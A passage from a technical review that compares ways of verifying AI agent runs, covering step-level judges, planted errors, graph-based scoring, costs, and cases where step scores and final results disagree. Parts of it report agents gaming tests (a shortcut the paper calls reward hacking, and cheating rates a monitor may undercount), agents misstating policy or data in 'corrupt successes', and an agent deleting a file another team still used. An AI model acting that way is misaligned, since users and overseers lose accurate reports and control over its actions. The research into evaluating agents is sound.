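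The Universal Verifier's outcome kappa is 0.58 in the main results, which use the revised labels and average three runs of the verifier. Two older verifiers, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, scored 0.36 and 0.31 on the same model, GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier accepted 8% of the failed agent runs, compared with 28% and 26% for the older verifiers, but it also rejected 31% of the successful ones. The annotators revised their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons but not the other verifiers', which may have made it look better by comparison.

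In-house experts labelled another 140 runs. On these, the outcome kappa was 0.64 and the verifier accepted 1% of failed runs. The same runs had also guided many rounds of changes to the verifier's design, so they are a weaker test than new runs would be. The kappa also varies by chance. When an AI agent later tried to improve the verifier, identical prompts gave outcome kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

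Annotators changed 34 outcome labels (16.6% of the total) after seeing the verifier's verdict, 31 of them from success to failure. The verdict may have biased some of these changes, but others were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. One annotator had trusted the result because the search filters were right, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same list.

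There is also good evidence that suggestions sway people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes. Some groups saw tags suggested by a model and others didn't. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own tags were the same. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but the workers felt they understood the task better.

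Theme-tagging is more subjective than checking a price, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions more. In a study of agent runs by Fan and colleagues, annotators could see step labels from three language models while they worked. A separate group then relabelled 100 of the runs without that help and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues conclude that the bias was probably small. The final labels matched each of the three models on only 66.9–72.1% of steps, which supports this. But the comparison can't show whether the five-point gap came from the new group or from the missing suggestions.

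In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test for social bias in chatbots, people rechecked only the cases where they had disagreed with an LLM judge, while seeing the judge's label and reasons. Their agreement with the judge rose from 0.79 to 0.97. It could hardly have fallen, because nobody rechecked the cases where they had already agreed. The paper warns against reading 0.97 as independent agreement.

Labels made before annotators see the verifier's verdict are therefore the safer test. Researchers could measure the bias directly by showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with plausible reasons and counting how many accept it.

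### Planted errors

*AgenTracer* (2025), like *Who&When Pro*, inserts an error into a successful run, so nobody has to find it afterwards. It keeps the altered run only if that run fails. Fang and colleagues also used planted errors to test Graph of Verification.

Researchers know where they planted a fault, but they are less certain that it caused the failure. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), a program picks a step at random, restarts the agent there with an instruction to make a particular kind of error, and labels that step as decisive if the run fails. But the agent may make a new mistake after the restart, and that mistake could cause the failure instead. To rule this out, researchers would have to restart from the same point without the planted error and see how often the run still fails. Keeping only failed runs also excludes faults the agent recovered from, some of which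 a verifier should arguably notice.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of faults in data pipelines, compared 258 tests on planted faults with 60 on real incidents. The table shows how often each model's first answer was correct.

| Model | Planted faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
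| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The models ranked in the same order on the planted faults and the real incidents, but the two sets had no fault types in common. Nearly all the real incidents were logic mistakes that raised no error message. Two of the models did better on the real incidents than on the planted faults, whereas methods tested on *Who&When Pro* scored much higher on planted errors. So planted errors aren't always easier, and a score on them is hard to convert into an expected score on natural failures. The figures in the last column are rough because there were only ten real incidents, each tested several times.

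### The benchmark's own success test

Many benchmarks already label each run as a success or failure, so comparing a task verdict with that label takes almost no extra work. King and colleagues tested their confidence scores against such labels. The labels don't show whether individual steps were correct. In the egg run with two cancelling errors, the final answer is right, so a verifier that missed both errors would count as correct.

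The success test can also be wrong. WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, comes with its own LLM judge, which passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For GPT-5's runs, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. Both judges are language models, so the gap alone doesn't show which is right. But on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, WebVoyager's judge passed 45% of the runs they had marked as failed, which suggests that it is too lenient. If researchers used that judge as the ground truth, a stricter and more accurate verifier would look worse.

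### Repairing the blamed step

Changing a step can provide evidence that it caused a failure, which labels can't prove. Guo and colleagues took 30 failed runs, replaced the output of the step that AgentEval identified as the cause with a correct reference output, and re-evaluated the later steps. Later scores improved in 26 of the 30 runs, and the average gain was 2.3 points on the five-point scale. They count these 26 runs as confirming the identified cause, and flag cases without improvement for human review.

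The test shows that the blamed output affected how later steps scored, but not that the error began there. Suppose an absolute judge scores the egg run with the single slip and the verifier wrongly blames step 3, which returned 8. If we replace the 8 with 9, step 4 can return 18 and its score rises. The test would confirm step 3 as the root cause, even though the error came from step 2.

As in the customer-service run, part of the gain may come from how the judge responds to better context, and an improved score does not necessarily mean the run succeeded.

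The test may be lenient. It confirmed 26 of 30 blamed steps (87%), while AgentEval's root cause accuracy was 72% when measured against human labels. The difference could be partly chance, since a result from such a small sample is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%.

A stronger test would restore the run to the blamed step, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, and let the agent continue several times with and without the repair. It would also repair other steps for comparison. If repairing an earlier step works equally well, the verifier has probably blamed a failure that propagated from that earlier step.

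Even then, the result depends on the definition of a root cause. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, uses two datasets that define it differently. In Who&When, correcting the root cause must make the run succeed. In LongRCA, the root cause is the earliest step that introduces an error that leads to the failure and that no later step corrects. In the expense audit with two misread documents, no step meets Who&When's definition, but the misread receipt meets LongRCA's. A repair test applies Who&When's definition, so it would mark the receipt as a wrong answer.

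### Why good node scores don't validate the verdict

Two verifiers can be equally accurate on steps but not on whole runs. Suppose each judges 100 flawless runs of ten steps and wrongly fails 50 of the 1,000 steps, so both are right on 95% of steps. The first verifier's mistakes all fall in five runs, while the second makes one mistake in each of 50 runs. If a run passes only when every step passes, the first verifier gives the right verdict on 95 runs and the second on 50.

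Real verifiers show a milder version of this. Across the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, step accuracy and final-outcome accuracy were strongly correlated (0.814). Yet some Llama and Qwen models had nearly the same outcome accuracy, about 57%, but clearly different step accuracy.

Researchers need to test the aggregation rule separately, with the node scores held fixed. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the steps of eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. Picking the attempt with the most steps labelled correct gave the right answer 37.7% of the time. Using the same labels to pick the attempt with the highest share of correct steps gave the right answer 45.3% of the time.

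AgentEval's headline figures all concern steps, but it also calculates a score for the whole run:

Q = Σwᵢ / Σ(wᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the score of step i, and wᵢ is one more than the number of steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In the egg plan, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the first three steps score 5 and the final multiplication scores 1, Q is 3.57. A single step with that score would pass, but the answer is wrong. The 0.84 agreement was measured on individual steps, so it doesn't show how often Q makes this kind of error.

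Sung and colleagues tested their aggregation rules separately from their step classifier, but on few held-out tasks: 35 for Date Understanding, 40 for Object Counting and 31 for Multi-step Arithmetic. With so few, one or two failures in a different place could change which rule looks best. They list no held-out tasks for GSM8K, although they report results for it.

A good combined score can still lead to poor decisions if the threshold is in the wrong place. The Universal Verifier's process scores had a correlation of 0.61 with those of individual annotators, and a run passed on process if it scored at least 0.8. Two people scoring the same run differed by 0.21 on average, enough to put them on opposite sides of that threshold. Someone who plans to accept or reject runs automatically should set the threshold on one set of runs, then use another set to count how many failures pass and how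 many successes are rejected.

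## Does checking subtasks find more errors than checking the whole?

Guo and colleagues compared AgentEval with three simpler methods on 150 runs in which experts had marked 195 of 987 steps as failing. One method had GPT-4o grade only the final output. Another had GPT-4o grade every step separately, with the same rubrics as AgentEval but no graph. The third applied their 47 hand-written rules.

| Method | Share of failing steps found | False positive rate |
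|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Each step separately | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Each step with the graph (AgentEval) | 0.89 | 0.07 |

AgentEval found about 174 of the 195 failing steps, while checking the final output found about 80. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which method is better at telling failed tasks from successful ones.

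### Failing steps and failed tasks

A check of the final output covers only the end of each run, so it can detect an earlier failure only if that failure visibly spoils the output. In the egg run with the single slip, a check that rejects the answer of 16 dollars is right about the task but examines only one of the three steps that fail the absolute standard. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to this restriction, not to worse judging.

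Someone deciding whether to accept a run needs to know how many failed runs a method rejects and how many successful runs it accepts. Recall of failing steps does not measure either. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative to subtask scoring, a judge that reads the whole trace at once.

The false positive rates are hard to reproduce. According to the paper's table of ratings, AgentEval gave a failing grade to 176 of the 195 failing steps, or 90%, which fits the published recall. It gave a failing grade to 13 of the other 792 steps, or 1.6%, far below the published false positive rate of 7%. The 7% may be based on something other than single steps.

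The evidence is better for a different use, detecting when an update has made an agent worse. Guo and colleagues simulated six kinds of update in each of three workflows. AgentEval detected 94% of the real declines, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Checking only the final output required four times as many test cases for the same statistical power, presumably because each run gives one score instead of several. In the four-month pilot, AgentEval raised 23 such alarms before release, of which the engineers judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false.

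### What the graph adds

Comparing AgentEval with separate step checks is fairer because both use the same judge and rubrics. Adding the graph raised recall by 22 points and halved the false positive rate.

Part of the gain probably comes from the earlier outputs that the graph gives the judge. The experiment doesn't include a judge that reads everything before the step in its original order, without the graph, so the 22-point gain may come more from context than from the graph's structure.

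In the ablation, replacing the LLM judge with rules lowered recall in detecting errors by 27 points, while removing the graph lowered it by 22. Guo and colleagues say that removing the graph caused the largest loss, but that is true only of finding the root cause, where it lowered the score by 34 points, compared with 21 for the switch to rules.

In the ablation, recall fell from 0.89 to 0.82 without the list of failure types. This is odd because AgentEval uses the list only after it has flagged a step, so the list shouldn't affect how many steps it flags. Either removing the list changed something else in the system, or differences of this size are partly noise.

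The graph's advantage over separate checks grew from 15 points for runs of up to three steps to 28 points for runs of six or more. The graph also helped weaker judges. With it, Llama 3 70B found 80% of the failing steps, more than GPT-4o found without it.

On traces from outside the company, AgentEval's recall was 0.83 for τ-bench's retail tasks, 0.79 for its airline tasks and 0.78 for SWE-bench. Checking only the final output gave a recall of 0.38 on τ-bench and 0.35 on SWE-bench. Guo and colleagues don't report a figure for checking steps separately on these traces, so the results don't show what the graph contributed. They also labelled these traces themselves, whereas outside experts labelled the company's traces. Two graduate students relabelled 40 of the τ-bench traces, with an agreement of 0.74.

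### Two tests on written reasoning

Fang and colleagues compared separate checks with a judge that reads everything at once, but on mathematical solutions rather than agents. Their first test uses number triangles. A triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number remains. In about half of the triangles, a program changed one digit in one of the sums.

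The holistic judge read the whole triangle to identify the first error. The proposed method, Graph of Verification, gave the same model one addition at a time. The F1 score here combines the share of correct triangles that a method accepts with the share of flawed ones in which it finds the first error.

| Starting numbers | Additions | Qwen2.5 7B, whole | Qwen2.5 7B, one at a time | Qwen2.5 72B, whole | Qwen2.5 72B, one at a time |
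|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 82.3 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 72.8 | 84.8 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 8 | 28 | 51.5 | 70.7 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

The larger model hardly got worse as the triangles grew, as long as it checked one addition at a time. This requires very reliable checks, because a judge that accepts 98% of correct triangles with 28 additions can wrongly reject only about one addition in 1,400, assuming its mistakes are independent. The smaller model was less reliable on single additions, which may be why its score still fell.

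This case is close to ideal for checking each equation separately, and the graph contributes very little. Each equation contains its own inputs, so the judge received only the equation. It would have missed a number miscopied from the row above, but the planted errors were all in the sums.

The separate checks also used far more computation than the holistic judge. In a comparison over 500 triangles with Qwen2.5 32B, the checks wrote about 2,800 tokens per triangle and the judge wrote about 150, which is too few to work through a long triangle. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the lighter load on the model in each check, but some of it may come from the extra writing, which a holistic judge could also do if prompted to.

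The second test in Graph of Verification uses ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which people have marked the first wrong paragraph. The model judged one paragraph at a time and was shown all the earlier paragraphs it had accepted. Across six models and three sets of problems, this method's F1 score was higher than the holistic judge's in 17 of 18 comparisons and equal in the other, Llama 3.3 70B on grade-school problems.

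The method was also more likely to reject correct solutions in 10 of the 18 comparisons. The table gives the results as percentages for OlympiadBench, the hardest set.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted, whole | Correct solutions accepted, by paragraph | First error found, whole | First error found, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 42.3 |
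| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.0 | 79.9 | 22.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.5 | 84.0 | 33.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0 | 64.6 | 30.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1 | 67.2 | 47.3 | 57.6 |

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often solutions are correct. With Llama 3.3 70B, checking by paragraph gives up 25.4 points on correct solutions and gains 26.1 on flawed ones. If half of the solutions are correct, the two methods come out about even. If 90% are correct, the holistic judge is right 84% of the time and the paragraph checks 64%. (These figures count a flawed solution as a success only if the judge names the right paragraph, so both methods would do better at simply rejecting flawed solutions.)

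The ProcessBench results don't show that the graph's arrows help either. The judge saw every earlier paragraph, so the "graph" was just the order of the text. Mukherjee and colleagues' method, in which a model identifies each step's premises, does use real dependencies. On the grade-school problems, it scored 74.1 with Qwen2.5 72B, below both the holistic judge (75.6) and Graph of Verification (80.3). On harder problems from MATH, it scored 66.5, above the holistic judge (60.7) but below Graph of Verification (75.2).

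All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models reason at length before answering, so a holistic judge built on one might not have the same trouble with long solutions.

### One reading, many marks

A judge can also mark every step in a single reading of the whole run. *trajectory-judge* tests what this adds, using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each case correctly in six steps, and a program then inserts one fault, such as issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged.

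Each faulty run has a clean version, so the study can report paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

Recall alone can be misleading. A Qwen2.5 14B judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that leave the reply unchanged, depending on the kind of fault. It could not have detected these faults from what it read, and it flagged the clean versions just as often, so Δ was 0. A Llama 3.1 8B judge told to check each step had a recall of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

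A further experiment varied both what the 14B judge read and what the prompt asked it to do.

| The judge reads | The prompt asks it to | Δ, faults that leave the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| the reply | judge the reply | 0 |
| the reply | check each step | about 0 |
| all steps | judge the reply | 0.69 |
| all steps | check each step | 1.00 |

Most of the difference came from showing the judge the steps, and the rest came from telling it to check each one. The judge did this in one pass with no graph. It was much worse at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the program had added an invented promise to the reply, such as a cancelled subscription that no record mentions. The promise was worded in four ways. The step-checking judge caught one wording in all 8 of its runs, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

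The advantage of checking steps was also less clear on natural failures. The same 14B model acted as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule checker found faults in 13 of them. The judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, and the judge that checked the steps flagged 6. Of the 47 runs that passed, they flagged 18 and 4, respectively. Reading only the reply caught more failures but raised many more false alarms, though some of those alarms may have been justified because the rule checker misses two kinds of fault.

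In a test with 2026 models, *OSWorld-Pro* uses GPT-5.6 to mark the subgoals of a whole desktop session in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was right about the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator. A judge that marked every subgoal as complete would have scored about 65%.

Sol was much weaker at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, with an F1 score of 61.9 against 91.6 for people. More reasoning didn't help. People marked 15.3% of the targeted subgoals as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. There is no version with a separate request for each subgoal, but the completion scores are already so high that such a version could improve them only a little.

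### Predicting which runs succeed

AgentEval's comparison doesn't measure how well a method separates successful runs from failed ones, but King and colleagues' tests of Confidence Reasoning Graphs do. The graphs had a clear advantage in calibration but a less consistent one in ranking. They ranked runs better than a single stated percentage when GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring, but not consistently when Qwen-3.8 27B did. On software repair, Qwen's rankings were worse with the graphs.

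Qwen's graphs also scored slightly lower on software-repair runs from Codex, another agent framework, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.63. Software repair may not suit this kind of decomposition, or Qwen may split the task badly, but the data are not enough to tell which.

When someone can write code to inspect the final state, that code can outperform both kinds of model judgement. On desktop tasks, Wei and colleagues' coded checks agreed with people more often than an LLM judge did, even though the judge could search the run for relevant screenshots. The gap was larger for tasks that relied on a terminal, where a screenshot shows only part of the output.

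### Checking the outcome claim by claim

*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, from November 2026, combines executed checks with a graph of claims. It works as follows:

1. A model turns the run into a graph of claims that ends with the claim that the delivered result meets the task. It does this before any check, so the findings can't influence the choice of claims.
2. Another model lists the conditions that the final result must meet. It sees the task and some facts about the starting state but nothing of the run, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like "the supplied tests pass".
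3. A critic looks for a wrong result that would meet all the conditions, or a right one that wouldn't. If it finds one, the list has to change.
4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, a second runs it on a copy of the agent's environment, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate.
5. A program, not a model, calculates the verdict. From best to worst, the verdicts are verified, supported, partial, unverified and refuted.

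A run is "supported" if every condition holds but some of the evidence is weaker than a conclusive test. It is "partial" if every completed check passed but some checks were impossible in the copied environment.

Each intermediate claim takes the worst status among itself and the claims it depends on, but the final claim's status depends only on its own list of conditions. In the egg run with two errors that cancel out, the claims about steps 2 and 3 could be refuted and the answer of 18 dollars still verified. The verdict is therefore an end-to-end check that the result meets many separate conditions.

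The main test used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with five recorded runs of each. For each task, the verifier had to pick a run that had passed the benchmark's own test. On 53 tasks, all five runs had the same outcome, so the choice mattered only on the other 36.

| Method | Model | Right choice, 36 tasks | Right choice, all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing transcripts in pairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
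| Comparing transcripts in pairs, best published result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Claims and executed checks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |

With the same model, executed checks were right on six more tasks than transcript comparison was. Of the 180 transcript scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided the choice.

However, the scoring rule favors verifiers that produce ties. A task counts as correct if any passing run is among the top-ranked ones, so a verifier that ranked all five runs equally would score 36 out of 36. The claims-based method has only a few possible verdicts, so it probably produces more ties than a method with fine-grained scores. Its true lead depends on how many of its 30 successes involved ties for the top rank.

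The graph's contribution is also unknown. Intermediate claims don't enter the ranking, and the paper leaves an ablation of the graph to future work. The gain more likely came from the verifier running programs in the agent's environment, while the method it was compared with only read transcripts.

The verifier made six mistakes on the 36 tasks. In two, it accepted a failed run because it had compared the result with data that the agent had produced. In two more, it rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally. In one of those runs, the program had imported Python's standard `sys` module when the task had named three other libraries. In the last two, the decisive checks couldn't run, in one case because they needed an image model that the test environment couldn't support.

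A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, avoided some errors of this kind but not others. One task asked for the fifth-closest document to a query. Luna verified a wrong answer by relying on the agent's own ranking, while Terra limited its findings to what the records showed and returned "partial". Both models rejected the program that imported `sys`.

The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to compute a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than a standard library, and the result had to satisfy a stated equation. One agent used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. The benchmark checked correctness on a single random matrix of each size, and its speed test discarded the answers without checking them. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the shortcut's result did not satisfy the equation.

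The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning the agent gamed the test. It could also be an ordinary rounding bug, although the agent left the shortcut in after its own stress test had exposed a similar failure.

### What checking costs

| Verifier | Judge model | Cost of checking one run |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval, Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | about $0.02 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph, King and colleagues | Qwen-3.8 27B | $0.04–0.07 |
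| One reading, *OSWorld-Pro* | GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum effort | $0.05 |
| One reading, *OSWorld-Pro* | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | $0.82 |

The *OSWorld-Pro* figures are the published totals divided by 305 runs. Runs range from about five steps in AgentEval's workflows to 55 steps with screenshots in *OSWorld-Pro*, so the table doesn't show which method is cheapest for a given run. Sauron, the evidence-gathering verifier from Sanayei and colleagues, cost about $3 per run.

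AgentEval got its best recall, 0.89, with GPT-4o, but its price of 2 cents is for GPT-4o-mini, which found 83% of the failing steps and had a false positive rate of 11%. A smaller judge is better value in *OSWorld-Pro*, where Luna cost about a sixteenth as much as Sol and judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly, compared with 94.1% for Sol.

The cost of a check also matters relative to the cost of the run. In King and colleagues' tests, agents cost an average of $0.15 per run on office workflows, $0.95 on SkillsBench and $1.06 on SWE-bench Verified. A check that costs 4 to 7 cents adds between a quarter and a half to the cost of an office run, but only 4–7% to the cost of a SWE-bench Verified run.

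Separate checks usually cost more than one reading by the same model. Graph of Verification cost 3.6 times as much as the holistic judge on the grade-school problems, where each check repeated the earlier paragraphs, and 9.5 times as much on the triangles. Extra computation doesn't always help, though. In *trajectory-judge*, a majority vote over three readings tripled the time per run and found no more faults.

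*Agent-as-a-Verifier* is by far the slowest. It takes tens of minutes to check a run that an agent can produce in about three minutes for 2 cents. The agent could make several more attempts during one check, but a user would still need a way to choose between them.

AgentEval also takes 20 to 30 hours of work to set up for each new workflow, or 12 to 18 if the team already has a similar one. At 80 dollars an hour, 25 hours cost 2,000 dollars, as much as checking 100,000 runs with the small judge. Early experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that having GPT-4o draft the expected graph cuts set-up time by about 40%. Confidence Reasoning Graphs need no set-up for each workflow, so they may be cheaper overall for a team with only a few thousand runs, even though each check costs more.

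## When do subtask scores and the final result disagree?

Subtask scores and the final result can each be good or bad, and the egg problem has an example of every combination.

| | Result right | Result wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every subtask passes | The clean run gives 13, then 9, then 18 dollars | The planner thinks the question asks how many eggs Janet sells, so the plan stops after step 3 and the answer is 9 eggs |
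| At least one subtask fails | Two errors cancel out, giving 12, then 9, then 18 dollars | The single slip gives 12, then 8, then 16 dollars |

Subtask scores and the final result can disagree because the process and the result differ in quality, or because the verification is mistaken. The run with two cancelling errors has a bad process and a good result, and a better verifier would still report both. In the run that answers 9 eggs, every subtask passes only because the plan lacks the last multiplication, so a verifier with the right plan would fail that run.

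### Low scores with a good result

A verifier may penalize a run for an error the agent has already corrected. In the support-case example from King and colleagues, the graph omitted the agent's correction of a rejected status, so the policy claim scored 0.10 and the run scored only 0.08, even though it succeeded. Two other claims scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the policy claim had also scored 0.95, the run would have scored about 0.76.

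King and colleagues blame the construction of the graph, not the scoring, since 0.10 is a sensible score to give when only the rejection is visible. They point out that a user can open the graph, find the step and overrule the score. An automatic threshold would reject the run. AgentEval takes the latest attempt as a step's result, which would probably have avoided the problem.

A correction clears an error only if the failed attempt had no lasting effect. The rejected status changed nothing, so the correction cleared that error. But if an agent emails the wrong customer and then the right one, the wrong customer still has the email, so a low score for that step is fair.

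A mistake on an unnecessary step can also lower the score of a good run. In *ArbiGraph*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave models graphs of 18 problems in which only the answer to one final problem counted. In one version, eight of the problems had no connection to the final one, and the prompt listed all the dependencies. GPT-OSS-120B still requested the input for at least one of the eight in 98.4% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 71.9% and Gemma-4-31B-it in 45.5%. A mistake on one of these problems can't change the final answer, but it would lower a mean, minimum or product taken over every node. A verifier could trace the dependencies back from the final step and score only the steps it reaches. That works if the graph includes every dependency and the extra steps don't change anything the user cares about.

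The agent may also take a valid route that the graph's designer did not foresee. *trajectory-judge* tests this on a small scale with a rule that requires a customer-support agent to use its tools in a fixed sequence. On scripted runs, the rule caught all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and it raised no false alarms. On runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the main rule checker had passed. Some of the 27 may contain real faults, because the main checker can't detect that kind of error. But the scripted runs could not show how the rule treats other acceptable sequences, because every clean one follows the same six steps.

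### A right result by a forbidden or lucky route

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes the benchmark's test but breaks a rule on the way. They had three models attempt τ-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 then read each transcript, along with the policy and the expected solution, and answered six yes-or-no questions:

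- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report data accurately?
- Did it respect the user's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the user's questions?

Under a veto rule, a successful run still counted as a success only if all six answers were yes. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

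| Agent | Domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi by the usual measure, but a lower one when runs with violations count as failures. This stricter scoring reduces consistency across attempts even more. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts for 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation for only 24%.

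Most of these violations seem to be real. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. They read only runs that the judge had flagged, so this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have favoured it.

The violations vary a lot in seriousness, but the veto applies equally to all of them. In the airline tasks, 35% of GPT-5's violations were actions that broke policy, and 30% were false statements about the policy. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. If an agent changes the booking correctly but quotes the customer a false price, that price is arguably part of the result, and a stricter final check would catch it.

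Some runs passed by accident. The simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried the action out.

*AgentLens* (2026) studies software repair, where an agent can reach a correct patch through a poor process that breaks no rules. It identifies 122 "Lucky Passes", runs with a correct patch but a low process score. They make up 0.5% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model. Ten tasks account for 63.1% of them, so their frequency also depends heavily on the task. The process probably should matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent for future patches, though a user who needs only one working patch may not care.

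Agents may also cheat outright. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The lowest cheating rate was 0.8% of runs, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case the article describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a file that another team was still using. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because the LLM monitor that looks for cheating may miss some.

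### High scores with a bad result

A verifier that scores the steps in a trace may not notice when the agent skipped one. In *trajectory-judge*, all 13 faults that the rule checker found in the real agent's runs were early stops, mostly in cases the agent should have passed to a person. The step-checking judge missed 7 of them, in which the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The same judge had caught 44 of 50 early stops inserted by a program, but those ended with a holding message, which may have made them easier to spot.

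A misread goal has a similar effect, because every step can be correct in a plan built on the wrong goal. Some models often misread goals. Mistral, for example, respected the user's stated wishes in only 74% of its airline runs. One safeguard is to list the conditions for success from the task alone, as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* does, so the agent's interpretation can't influence them.

Agents can also lose information between steps, and Golikov and colleagues' main experiment measures how much solving problems together affects the results. They used mathematics problems and questions about what a piece of Python code returns. Each problem keeps its own input, but the agent must report its answers to the preceding problems in the graph to receive it. A tool returns the intended input if all the reported answers are right. Otherwise, it returns another valid input with a different answer and gives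 no warning, so an uncorrected error carries through to the final problem.

They chose problems that each model had solved reliably and ran each one alone 30 to 50 times. Multiplying the success rates of all 18 problems gives the accuracy to expect if errors are independent and no harder to avoid in a long task. They then arranged the same problems in several ways:

- In a chain, each problem depends on the one before.
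- In a braid, two branches start from the same problem and meet at the end.
- In a fan, the graph spreads out from one problem and comes back together.
- A shuffled braid has the same problems and arrows as the braid, but the prompt lists some problems before the ones they depend on.

The table gives accuracy on the final problem, in per cent.

| Model | Problems | Expected | Chain | Braid | Fan | Shuffled braid |
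|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | mathematics | 73.7 | 31.3 | 34.3 | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Python | 72.3 | 43.6 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mathematics | 90.0 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Python | 96.9 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | mathematics | 90.6 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 43.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Python | 99.1 | 56.4 | 53.2 | 50.6 | 41.0 |

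Accuracy was below the expected figure in every case. Averaged over the chain, braid and fan, the shortfall was 45.0 points for Gemma, 35.6 for Qwen and 11.0 for GPT-OSS. The shape of the graph had no consistent effect. With both kinds of problem combined, the braid and the fan differed from the chain by less than 5 points for every model, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Shuffling the list had a larger effect on Gemma, which scored 16.3 points lower than on the ordinary braid.

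Only a minority of the failures occurred because agents forgot or garbled earlier answers. Outside the shuffled braid, 78% to 100% of failed runs first went wrong at a problem for which the agent had received the right input. The models seem to solve each problem slightly less well when it is part of a larger task. In mathematics chains, Qwen's accuracy on the first problem fell from 98.4% to 92.9%, even though that problem needs no earlier answer. A loss of only 4.6 points per problem accounts for Qwen's whole fall from 73.7% to 31.3% on these chains. In the shuffled mathematics braid, however, 36% of Gemma's failures began at a problem whose input it had never requested, compared with 7% in the ordinary braid.

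These results suggest that testing an agent's subtasks separately and multiplying the success rates is a poor way to predict its overall success. They don't count against scoring the steps of an actual run, because the trace contains the wrong answers and a good judge could find them.

### Can the agent's own words sway the judge?

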